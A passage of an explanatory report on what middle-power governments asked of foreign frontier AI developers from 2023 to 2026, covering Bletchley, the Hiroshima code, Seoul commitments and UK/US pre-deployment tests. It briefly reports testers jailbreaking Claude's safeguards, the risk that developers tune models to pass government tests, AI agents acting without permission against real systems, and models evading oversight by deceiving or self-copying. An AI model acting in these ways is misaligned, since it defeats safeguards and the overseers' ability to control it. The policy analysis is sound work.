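# What Middle Powers Have Asked of Foreign Frontier AI Developers, 2023–2026

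## Who is asking whom, and what can be asked for?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, answer questions in biology or law, and work through long tasks on a computer. Almost all the companies that train these models, called frontier developers, have their headquarters in the United States or China, but their customers and the people a failure could hurt live all over the world. Other governments have therefore been making requests of foreign developers, and of the US and Chinese governments, at least since the UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Some have asked for test results or notice of accidents, others have wanted to test the models themselves, and a few have asked for a way to check that the companies keep their promises.

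Definitions of "frontier AI" vary. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it broadly to include specialised models and the agents and robots that run on them. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a survey of 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for the most capable general-purpose models. Some legislators want a threshold that companies can check for themselves, so they use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. California's Senate Bill 53, a state law of 2025, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10²⁵.

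### Where the developers are

Training a frontier model takes a great many specialised chips, and few countries have them. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, OECD.AI, reports that in October 2025 US firms controlled nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, while China held 15 percent and Europe 5 percent. That left a little over 5 percent for all other countries, including Japan, Korea, Canada and the Gulf states. (The article's views are its authors' own, not the OECD's.) The training of leading models looks even more concentrated. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, adds up the estimated training compute of the models in the research group Epoch AI's database, with data to August 2026, and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

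Middle powers look less far behind in counts of "notable" models, because a notable model need not be a frontier one. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites the Korean science ministry's totals for 2025, which were 59 for the United States, 35 for China and eight for South Korea. Brookings adds that the Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese systems. Britain had one notable model that year, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian newspaper article that draws on Stanford University's AI Index.

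Distance from the developer gives a country little protection. Training largely determines what a model can do, and every product built on the model has those abilities. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. The developer's choice of training data and safety tuning determines whether a model can produce it, but a user can produce it wherever the model is available. The same is true of a model that can find flaws in hospital software. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, the developer cannot recall it. The danger can also arise before a product launches. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts of AI agents that had acted without permission against real systems during tests. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), reproduced on Government.nl, states and companies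 accepted that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact".

Schwab and colleagues write that a state in this position has to govern models made by companies "it cannot license or tax". That goes slightly too far, since a government can tax sales on its territory and close its market. But it cannot order a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou to change how it trains its next model. It can ask the company or the company's home government for such a change.

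The second route also has a weakness. As Delo notes, no US federal law obliges developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, so Washington may not have this information when a foreign ministry asks for it. The Chinese government has wide powers over its technology companies but has spread oversight across several agencies. Many of the best technical experts work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to the companies' most advanced models.

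### Which states count as middle powers

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. A loose definition is enough to follow these requests: a state with diplomatic or economic weight that does not lead in frontier AI, which in practice means a state other than the United States and China. The Chatham House research paper *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses the term in much the same way, for countries that cannot compete with the two leaders but still aim to influence how AI develops and who governs it. UTS (2025), an Australian university, names Britain, France and South Korea as examples. The term is also applied more broadly. In autumn 2026, 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, issued a joint statement on frontier AI, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes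 all of them as "arguably" middle powers, from Australia and Canada to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

Schwab and colleagues use a stricter test. They define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that has influence in AI markets or rule-making but hosts no frontier developer, meaning that no company headquartered there has trained a model at or above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Three countries are hard to classify under this test.

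The UK is the most awkward case. The sample treats it as a state without a frontier developer, although Google DeepMind, one of the leading laboratories, has its headquarters in London. This makes sense only if laboratories are classified by the location of their parent company, in this case Alphabet, in California. British law can reach the laboratory's offices and staff, but a company under US jurisdiction has the final say over what Google releases and to whom. A British request to Google DeepMind is therefore partly domestic and partly foreign.

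France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both train and release general-purpose models, though outside estimates put both below California's compute threshold. Mistral's independence has limits, as Brookings points to its growing reliance on Nvidia for chips and on Microsoft for financing and customers. Still, each government has a national company to consider when it drafts a request. A high compute threshold would limit the request to foreign developers, while a low enough one would also cover Mistral and Cohere. Both companies signed the Paris declaration alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

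### Disclosure, access and verification

Suppose a developer announces that its new model gives no real help to someone who wants to make a dangerous virus. A foreign government can respond in three ways.

A middle power can ask for disclosure, in which the developer itself tells the public or a government about its models, tests or incidents. The government learns which tests the developer ran and what the developer says it found. The developer may be the only source on some matters, such as a near miss inside its laboratory. But the government learns only what the developer knows and chooses to share, and it cannot see what the developer left out.

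Access lets an outside evaluator examine or test the model. A government institute could run a human uplift test, which compares what people can do with the model's help to what they can do without it. The institute picks the questions and sees the answers. How much it learns depends on whether the company provides the public version with its safeguards on, a version without them, or internal logs as well. It learns nothing about models it doesn't receive. The UK's AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate, and Schwab and colleagues observe that it tests the models companies choose to submit.

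Verification, the most demanding request, means that an outside body can check a claim or commitment without relying on the developer's word. Access sometimes achieves this, for instance when an institute repeats the company's virus test and gets the same result. But many commitments concern the company's conduct, and questioning the model can't verify that. An inspector would need to examine computing records, question staff or visit the site to establish whether the model on sale is the one the institute tested, or whether the company really paused a training run.

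Lawyers and officials often use "verification" more broadly. Schwab and colleagues include audits, certification and conformity assessment, and group verification with evaluation, which measures what a model does. Of the 136 provisions they found across the two, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some overlap. A company that assesses itself has not verified anything in the stricter sense, though it has disclosed something if it hands over the result.

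"Access" can mean permission to test a model, but diplomats also use the word for permission to use one. A ministry or hospital with the second kind of access gets the finished product under the seller's terms, usually with the safeguards on. It may benefit greatly but learn little about the model's dangers. Conversely, an institute can test a model that nobody in its country can buy.

Access to frontier models has become a strong concern in its own right. In 2026 Anthropic extended Mythos, then its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) recounts that less than two weeks later the US government told the company to cut off all foreign access, then later lifted the restriction. According to the paper, foreign governments fear missing the benefits of advanced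 AI while bearing the brunt of its harms. A state in that position has reason to ask the same company for both access and tests, and it may hesitate to press hard for tests if it also hopes to remain a customer.

### How firmly a request is put

Governments can ask for any of these things politely or insist on them. To tell which they have done, it helps to look at who is addressed, which verb the drafters chose, whether they set a deadline or threshold, and what happens after a refusal.

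A request to "frontier developers" or to a named company makes clear who should act, while one addressed to "all stakeholders" does not. A request to a developer's home government is less direct, because that government must then get the company to act.

The verbs of diplomacy range in strength, roughly, from "encourage" and "invite" through "call for" and "should" to "must" and "shall". It is easy to read too much into the stronger ones. The statement from the 2025 Paris summit used "must" where diplomats would normally write "should", but the word applied to countries' ownership of their own transition strategies, not to developers. A commentary on the website of eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, nevertheless emphasizes it. Schwab and colleagues found "must"-type requirements in 94 of the 382 provisions they coded, but most of the 94 were in documents that create no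 enforceable duty.

A company can agree to a request that has no deadline and then wait, or agree to one that has no threshold and then maintain that the text does not cover its model. Drafters often leave these gaps. In the same survey, most provisions on testing named a kind of test but did not define what would count as failing it. No instrument outside the EU and its member states set a deadline for reporting incidents of a defined severity.

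A developer that refuses a request may be fined, lose a contract or a market, get some bad publicity, or face no consequences. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr's argument that middle powers should make entry to their combined markets conditional on pre-deployment testing (testing before release to users) and independent audits. Combining the markets matters because a developer could probably afford to lose one mid-sized market. Governments can also put pressure on developers without passing a statute. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", and Japan's guideline on government purchases of generative AI gives developers a reason to comply if they want to sell to the Japanese state.

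The type of text limits what the drafters can threaten. A declaration is a political promise that no court will enforce. After the Paris declaration of November 2026, BetaKit reported that it was not yet clear how anyone would enforce the companies' commitments. A UN General Assembly resolution carries the weight of the states that vote for it, but under the UN Charter the Assembly can only make recommendations to states on such matters. A treaty binds the states that ratify it and normally reaches a company only through the law of one of those states, so a treaty that the United States has not ratified does not oblige Washington to regulate OpenAI. Schwab and colleagues describe the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, as the only binding international treaty on the subject. A national law can bind companies directly, including foreign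 ones that do business in the country, and a regulator can fine them or bar their products, though the fine is harder to collect if the company keeps no assets there. Only 22 percent of the provisions in the survey were in binding law.

Two invented sentences show how the marks work together. The weak one reads, "We encourage all relevant stakeholders to promote transparency about the risks of advanced AI, as appropriate." The strong one, written as a statute, reads, "A developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations shall give the national AI security institute access to the model, and to the records of the developer's own safety tests, thirty days before offering it to users in this country; the regulator shall bar from sale any model whose developer refuses."

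| | Weak sentence | Strong sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of request | Disclosure, with no stated content | Access to test, and verification of the developer's reported test results |
| Addressee | "All relevant stakeholders" | Any developer above the compute line |
| Verb | "Encourage" | "Shall" |
| Deadline or threshold | None | Thirty days before release; 10²⁶ operations |
| What follows refusal | Nothing | Loss of the national market |

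Changing "encourage" to "must" would do little to strengthen the weak sentence, because nobody could tell who had failed to comply, or when. Without its last clause, the strong sentence would still impose a clear duty, but if a developer refused, the institute could do little more than publish the refusal. Even with that clause, the strong sentence does not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own use, because the thirty days never start if the model is never offered to users.

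## What did the UK obtain from developers at Bletchley in 2023?

In May 2023, before the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he got each of them to agree that a new task force of British officials could test the company's latest models before release. In June he announced that the companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes", though his staff were still trying to work out what that meant.

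Three more texts followed in the autumn. On 27 October, several companies published their safety policies at the government's request. On 1 November, the first day of the summit at Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The next day, a smaller group of governments met with AI companies and issued a statement on testing. Only the testing statement gave anyone outside the companies a role in examining models.

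### The companies' safety policies

Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, made her request in September. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas the request covered, including how a company tests its models, what it reports to governments, how it watches for misuse and how it protects its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Under one area, "responsible capability scaling", a company would plan in advance which risks it would monitor, whom it would notify, and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow or pause its work. Companies returned to this subject in their commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

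The government's announcement, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, named six companies: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The page that collects the policies also includes Inflection's.

This was a fairly precise request for disclosure. The government sent it to particular companies and specified what they should write about, with the summit as a deadline. But a company that ignored the request risked only embarrassment, and the government announced no check on whether the answers were true. On the same day, it also published its own list of good practices, which it said did "not represent government policy that must be enacted".

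### The declaration

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, so the home governments of nearly all frontier developers accepted the text. It is mainly a statement of shared concern. The signatories agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and that developers of unusually powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them.

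The countries at the summit came closest to a request in one sentence of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They "encourage all relevant actors to provide context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about those actors' plans to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities.

This request covers only the disclosure of plans, so a developer could comply without releasing any test results. "All relevant actors" doesn't identify any company, and "context-appropriate" lets each one judge how much to reveal. The sentence includes no date or capability threshold, and a company faces no consequences for staying silent. It is almost as weak as the invented example in the previous section. The broad membership may partly explain this, since the US and China both had to accept the wording.

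Further down, the signatories did say that they wanted more transparency from "private actors developing frontier AI capabilities". But they listed this among the things that each country might pursue through its own policies, and acknowledged that national approaches might differ. The companies did not sign anything on the first day.

### The testing statement

The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants in the smaller second-day meeting as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, the UK and the EU, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had agreed the declaration a day earlier, but neither China nor any Chinese company is on the list, and the meeting gave nobody a way to test models made in China.

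The participants agreed that tests should address dangers to national security, public safety and society, and should take place before and after a model's deployment. This went well beyond the declaration because outsiders would examine the models. But governments took on the role of "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" only for models "developed within their countries". Read literally, that makes the US government responsible for arranging tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Britain could take part through a further clause about working with other governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities".

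Countries without a testing body of their own got less. The governments said they would plan to share test results with countries where a model was due to be deployed, if they could do so safely and appropriately. For most middle powers, this meant they might get to read someone else's findings. The statement preserved every government's right to protect its citizens from models used in its territory, but it gave no government any new power to do so.

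A company could also agree to the statement and still withhold its models from testers. The statement doesn't say how long before release testers should receive a model, or whether they should get the weights, a version without safeguards, or only the customer product. It has no rule for a company that refuses access or that releases a model after learning of a serious flaw, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the test results.

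In the press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Sunak called the outcome a "historic agreement" and said that companies should no longer "mark their own homework". In the same release, Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) called the outcome a "non-binding agreement", which is closer to the text. Some later accounts credited the companies with more than they had promised in public. China Daily (2024), drawing on a Financial Times article, wrote that they had signed commitments to submit their software to Britain's new institute and possibly to change it if the institute found faults, but the published statement contains neither promise.

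### From a promise of access to actual tests

The UK's own contribution was the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which Sunak announced on 26 October 2023 and launched at the summit. It built on the task force and, according to TIME, had £100 million of public money, about ten times the budget of its American counterpart. Singapore immediately agreed to work with it on evaluation methods, and Canada followed in May 2024. The government said the institute would not designate any system as "safe" and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions", as quoted by Out-Law News, so even a complete set of tests would not have given the UK a veto over releases.

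The UK government and the laboratories had already disagreed about how deep the access should go. TIME reports that in the weeks after Sunak's June announcement, his government asked the laboratories for their model weights, which would have let testers examine the inside of a model and run it on government computers. The companies refused to consider it, fearing that if they gave their most valuable property to one government, others would demand the same. Officials soon found that they could do the tests they had in mind through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately admitted that they should never have made it. The omission of depth of access from the November statement was therefore probably deliberate.

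Testing on the companies' own servers raised another problem, because a company could watch the tests and adjust its model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the institute's tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves. The testers, in turn, would enter no classified material. They would ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, reasoning that a model able to design experiments for one could do so for the other. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that if the institute came to need the weights, "We will ask again, more intensely".

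By February 2024 the companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a flaw, according to Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*. Neither point was covered in the November statement. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, replied that the "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". That is a fair paraphrase of the principle, but China Daily also reported that, in the view of people close to them, the companies were not legally obliged to change or delay a product because of the tests.

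Relying on press reports, *Safety first?*, a May 2024 article from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI and data, said that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the pre-release access it had requested to their latest models. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published the same month, described "real engagement" from the leading companies but mentioned pre-deployment testing of only one frontier model, which is compatible with the article's account. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* noted that AISI would not say which companies' models it had tested, so outsiders could not check further. Three people later told TIME that AISI had examined Google's Gemini Ultra before its launch, and two of them said that the test had found no significant new risks.

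Access improved in the summer of 2024. In June, Anthropic disclosed that AISI had tested a near-final version of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with the US institute. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argued that the access was probably shallow, because Anthropic had described its methods for getting the model to answer without refusing as internal. The post inferred this from what Anthropic left out, so it can't establish how much the testers saw. In November, Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer, reported in *Our First Year* that it had evaluated 16 models. That total doesn't measure the companies' cooperation, because it includes models already on sale, which anyone could test. TIME could identify only "at least three" frontier models that AISI had tested before their public launch.

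### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The fullest public evidence of what access involved comes from two joint exercises by the UK and US institutes in late 2024, the first on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the second on OpenAI's o1. The institutes ran separate tests and shared their findings. In many of the tests, the model acted as an agent. It was given a task and some software tools, then proposed a command, received the result, and continued until it succeeded or ran out of steps.

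The figures below come from the institutes' summaries, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, both published by NIST, the US standards agency that housed the American institute. Scores in brackets are for the best comparison model.

| | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 22 October 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
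| Publication of results | 19 November 2024 | 18 December 2024 |
| Areas tested | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards | Biology, cyber, software and AI development |
| US test of 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% solved (35%) | 45% solved (35%) |
| UK software engineering tasks | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK general reasoning tasks | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |
| UK biology findings | Not published | Not published |

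The most troubling result was that the British team could routinely get round the version of Claude's safeguards it tested, using a mix of public and privately developed jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. The institutes gave their findings to Anthropic before the release. It is harder to establish whether the company changed anything as a result because AISI often does not disclose what developers have done about its findings, as TIME observed.

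The technical report on Claude, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), describes the testers' time only as "a limited period of access", and the report on o1 uses the same phrase. The institutes acknowledged that, because time was short, users would probably find better ways than the testers had to draw out a model's abilities and, in Claude's case, to defeat its safeguards. The institutes also spent much less on each task than a human worker would have cost, so the scores may understate what a determined user could achieve. In both reports they warned readers not to take the results as a sign that a model was safe or appropriate for release.

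According to the companion report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the institutes received an early version of o1 that had trouble using software tools and lacked some of the protections planned for the public version. The testers adapted their software to compensate, but they expected that a better-tuned version might score higher. The low score for software engineering may therefore reflect the early version's problems as much as the product's ability. These tests were access in the full sense, but they could not verify the safety of the o1 that customers received, because that was a different version.

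The developers' own documents added little. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms that the joint test took place, and OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) does the same but notes that the results are "not included". The results became public four weeks after Claude's release and 13 days after o1's, and a government that could not get them privately from London or Washington would have had to wait until then.

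It is also unclear how much the UK's access depended on the US institute, which had signed its own access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and brought in experts from the National Security Agency and other federal bodies for the o1 tests. The UK might have got less access by itself in those two cases, but the June test of the earlier Claude suggests it would still have got some.

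Access remained uneven through 2025, when the AI Safety Institute (AISI) became the AI Security Institute. Google DeepMind did not give the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it that March. Anthropic said in September that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information, and that their findings had led it to change its defences. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* mentions that account and reports that the company withheld a newer model from the institute in 2026. Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, but this had still not happened when Schwab and colleagues surveyed the field in 2026.

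### The scientific report

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN took part, and AISI provided the secretariat. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the full report on 29 January 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *DSIT publishes International AI Safety Report 2025* describes it as a snapshot of scientific understanding that recommends no specific policies.

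Such a report is useful to a country with few experts of its own. Its officials can learn which dangers are supported by good evidence and where scientists disagree, and can then ask developers better questions. But the UK commissioned a review of existing research, so the report could compare only what companies and academics had already published, and it depended on what the companies had chosen to disclose. The work came with no right to query unreleased models, and developers did not have to answer inquiries. Because it was limited to published work, the report could not include AISI's biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, even though AISI was also running the report's secretariat.

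## What did Japan, Korea and the G7 ask companies to publish, and did they publish it?

Japan and South Korea worked mainly on what developers would put in writing, while the UK concentrated on testing. Under Japan's 2023 presidency, the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the United States) launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, G7 leaders issued a code of conduct for companies building advanced AI. South Korea then hosted the Seoul summit with the UK in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish their plans for dealing with severe risks. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, supported both efforts, so the requests did not come only from foreign governments.

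### The Hiroshima code

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* sets out 11 actions. Its main disclosure request is that developers publish a transparency report for "all new significant releases". Each report should cover the safety evaluations the developer ran, the model's limitations, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weak points.

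Developers should also share information about security risks and dangerous capabilities with one another and with "relevant public authorities, as appropriate". The G7 did not limit this phrase to home governments, so a Japanese ministry could claim to be a relevant authority for an American model sold in Tokyo. But "as appropriate" lets the company decide whether to share. The code also recommends independent external testing but gives no government the right to choose the tester.

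This request was fairly weak. The G7 addressed it to organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems", worded it with "should" and "encourage", and set no deadline, compute threshold or penalty. The leaders meant the code to serve "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance", but they promised to work on monitoring tools to help keep companies accountable.

### The OECD questionnaire

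The first such tool took 15 months. The G7 asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, for a way to monitor voluntary use of the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire in summer 2024 and launched it on 7 February 2025.

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the first round for Brookings in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. Companies answer 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects such as how they identify risks, protect their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. Answers can be any length, and the 24 reports filed by late November 2025 ran from 9 to 60 pages.

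The G7 asked in its code for a report on each significant release, but the OECD asks mostly about the organisation in its questionnaire and encourages companies to update their answers once a year. Thirteen of the 24 reports described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and only one focused more on specific models. A foreign official who wants the test results for a particular model would do better to check the developer's own documents.

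Several leading American developers submitted reports. OECD (2025) names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the first participants, and Amazon followed that October. The OECD's list of reports up to 19 November 2026 includes two from a Korean preparatory school, but none from Meta, xAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Korea's Naver and Samsung, or any Chinese company.

The OECD publishes companies' submissions in full and does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them. Bogen and colleagues found most of the answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies often described a process without making clear whether they already used it or only planned to. They mentioned red-teaming but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show how well it worked. The answers were vague partly because many of the questions amounted to "Does your organization do X?" Some of the largest model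 developers, which had the most to report, linked to their own web pages instead of answering in detail, and they can change those pages later.

The reviewers wanted companies to disclose whether an outsider had audited any part of a report, who the auditor was and what they found. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, participants "strongly object" even to the milder pressure of having the reports ranked, arguing that any ranking could penalise honesty and deter companies from taking part.

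A second version followed on 28 May 2026, with separate questions for model developers and for companies that only use or adapt models. The changes OECD (2026) announced did not add an outside check. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete the new questionnaire, and about twenty of them, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere, had published reports by 19 November. Amazon and Mistral had also pledged but had not yet filed a report that year.

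### What companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul request was much firmer. The British and Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Each signatory promised to publish a "safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025 (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, in the policy archive AGORA).

In the framework, the company would set thresholds at which a model's risks became "intolerable", describe the safeguards that would keep risks below them, and explain what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case it would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK had asked companies to write about this "responsible capability scaling" in 2023, and they had now signed a promise to do so by a set date.

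The first 16 signatories included the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, whereas no Chinese company had joined the testing meeting at Bletchley. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, signed on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline.

The commitments were firm in some respects. They named the companies they applied to, used the verb "will", set a deadline and were fairly specific about contents. But they carried no penalty, and each company would set its own thresholds with "input" from others. The heads of government at Seoul only "note" the commitments in their declaration and do not adopt them as their own policy (AI Seoul Summit, 2024).

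The text also contains two broad exceptions. A company may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and the company itself makes that judgment. It may also change its approach over time if it publicly explains why.

### "Trusted actors"

Some of the most useful information, such as the full results of testing whether a model can help make biological weapons, is too dangerous to publish. The commitments address this in one sentence, under which companies "should" still give the details they cannot publish to "trusted actors", a group "including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". A note defines a home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters.

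A Korean official who wanted OpenAI's unpublished virus results could not rely on the sentence's reference to home governments, because OpenAI's is the United States. The word "including" leaves the list open, so OpenAI could also treat Korea's safety institute as a trusted actor. But Korea would have no grounds to insist, because the text never defines a trusted actor, this sentence uses "should" instead of the earlier "will", and "as appropriate" qualifies all of it.

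Korea and Britain, which announced the commitments, gained little from this clause. Korea is the home government of only two signatories, Naver and Samsung, and Britain of none, since Google signed for its DeepMind laboratory.

One argument for such a narrow clause is that details of how to get a dangerous answer out of a model become riskier as more people have them. The same worry lay behind the developers' refusal to give Britain their model weights in 2023. But a foreign government could count on seeing only the public framework. For anything more, it depended on the company's goodwill or on the home government.

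The commitments do offer one indirect route, because they say that companies assessing risks should consider tests by their home governments and by "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". The US government could therefore nominate a foreign institute as a tester, but it would not have to. Companies also promised to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models, so a company that involves no outsiders could keep the promise by saying so.

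### The plan for shared thresholds

The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued their own text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China attended the meeting but was not part of the agreement, according to MLex (2024). The ministers kept the geographical limit from Bletchley, describing their role as promoting external evaluations of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions".

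They went further on thresholds, saying that governments would work with companies and academics to identify the point at which a model's risks became severe. They gave two examples of abilities that might make a model's risks severe: meaningfully helping non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. With agreed thresholds, a foreign government could have compared every company's framework against the same standard.

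The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described the ministers' statement as countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". In the statement, ministers expressed only an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. The declaration from that summit set no thresholds, and companies continued to define their own.

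### Who published a framework

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, keeps a list of the frameworks. An early 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows eleven, including a draft from xAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve in March, a month after the Paris summit, and twelve again in its December edition.

| Headquarters | Had published by December 2025 | Had not |
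|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | None | 01.ai, MiniMax, Zhipu.ai |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | None |
| France | None | Mistral |

IBM and Samsung only partly kept the promise. METR notes that IBM summarised its existing practices without setting out a framework for severe risks, while Samsung's framework covers only AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also finds that eight of the 20 signatories had not kept the promise.

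Nine of the eleven American companies published, compared with three of the six from the middle powers themselves. Mistral had still not published ten months after the deadline, a summit hosted by its own government. The Chinese companies' record is worse, and it matters more to other governments because the US institutes and laws that give some view of American developers do not cover Chinese ones.

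The deadline seems to have helped. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (November 2025) found that more than half of the frameworks dated from 2025. Since METR's count stopped rising in March, most of those probably appeared in the weeks around the Paris summit.

### What the frameworks were worth

The companies had promised to do more than publish a document. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the first 16 signatories on everything they had agreed to do by 10 February and concluded that ten had fallen short, including Meta and xAI, even though both had published frameworks. Six companies got an F. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

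The most detailed review came in December from SaferAI, a research non-profit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Those industries have had decades to develop their practices, so the low scores are less damning than they look. But a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, which suggests that much of the shortfall was avoidable.

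The frameworks were weakest in the areas an outside government would need most. No company scored above 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without any measurable condition, and most companies used phrases like "may consider" when describing major steps such as a pause. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Officials in Ottawa or Canberra could not use such a framework to predict when the company would stop, or to judge afterwards whether it should have.

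The scores measure what companies wrote, and their practice may be better or worse. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, gives some idea of the gap. It scored companies' public conduct against earlier pledges, made to the US government in 2023. The average score was 52 percent overall, but only 17 percent for protecting model weights.

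Some promises also became weaker. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments vaguer or less strict without clear justification, although the Seoul text requires companies to give their reasons. Anthropic first issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by the time of METR's *Published company policies*. The most important change came in version 3.0, in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

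That is hard to reconcile with the promise made in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks stayed above the thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and may revise them, so no government could easily prove a breach. The company that loosened its pledge also received the highest marks in both reviews.

### The network of institutes

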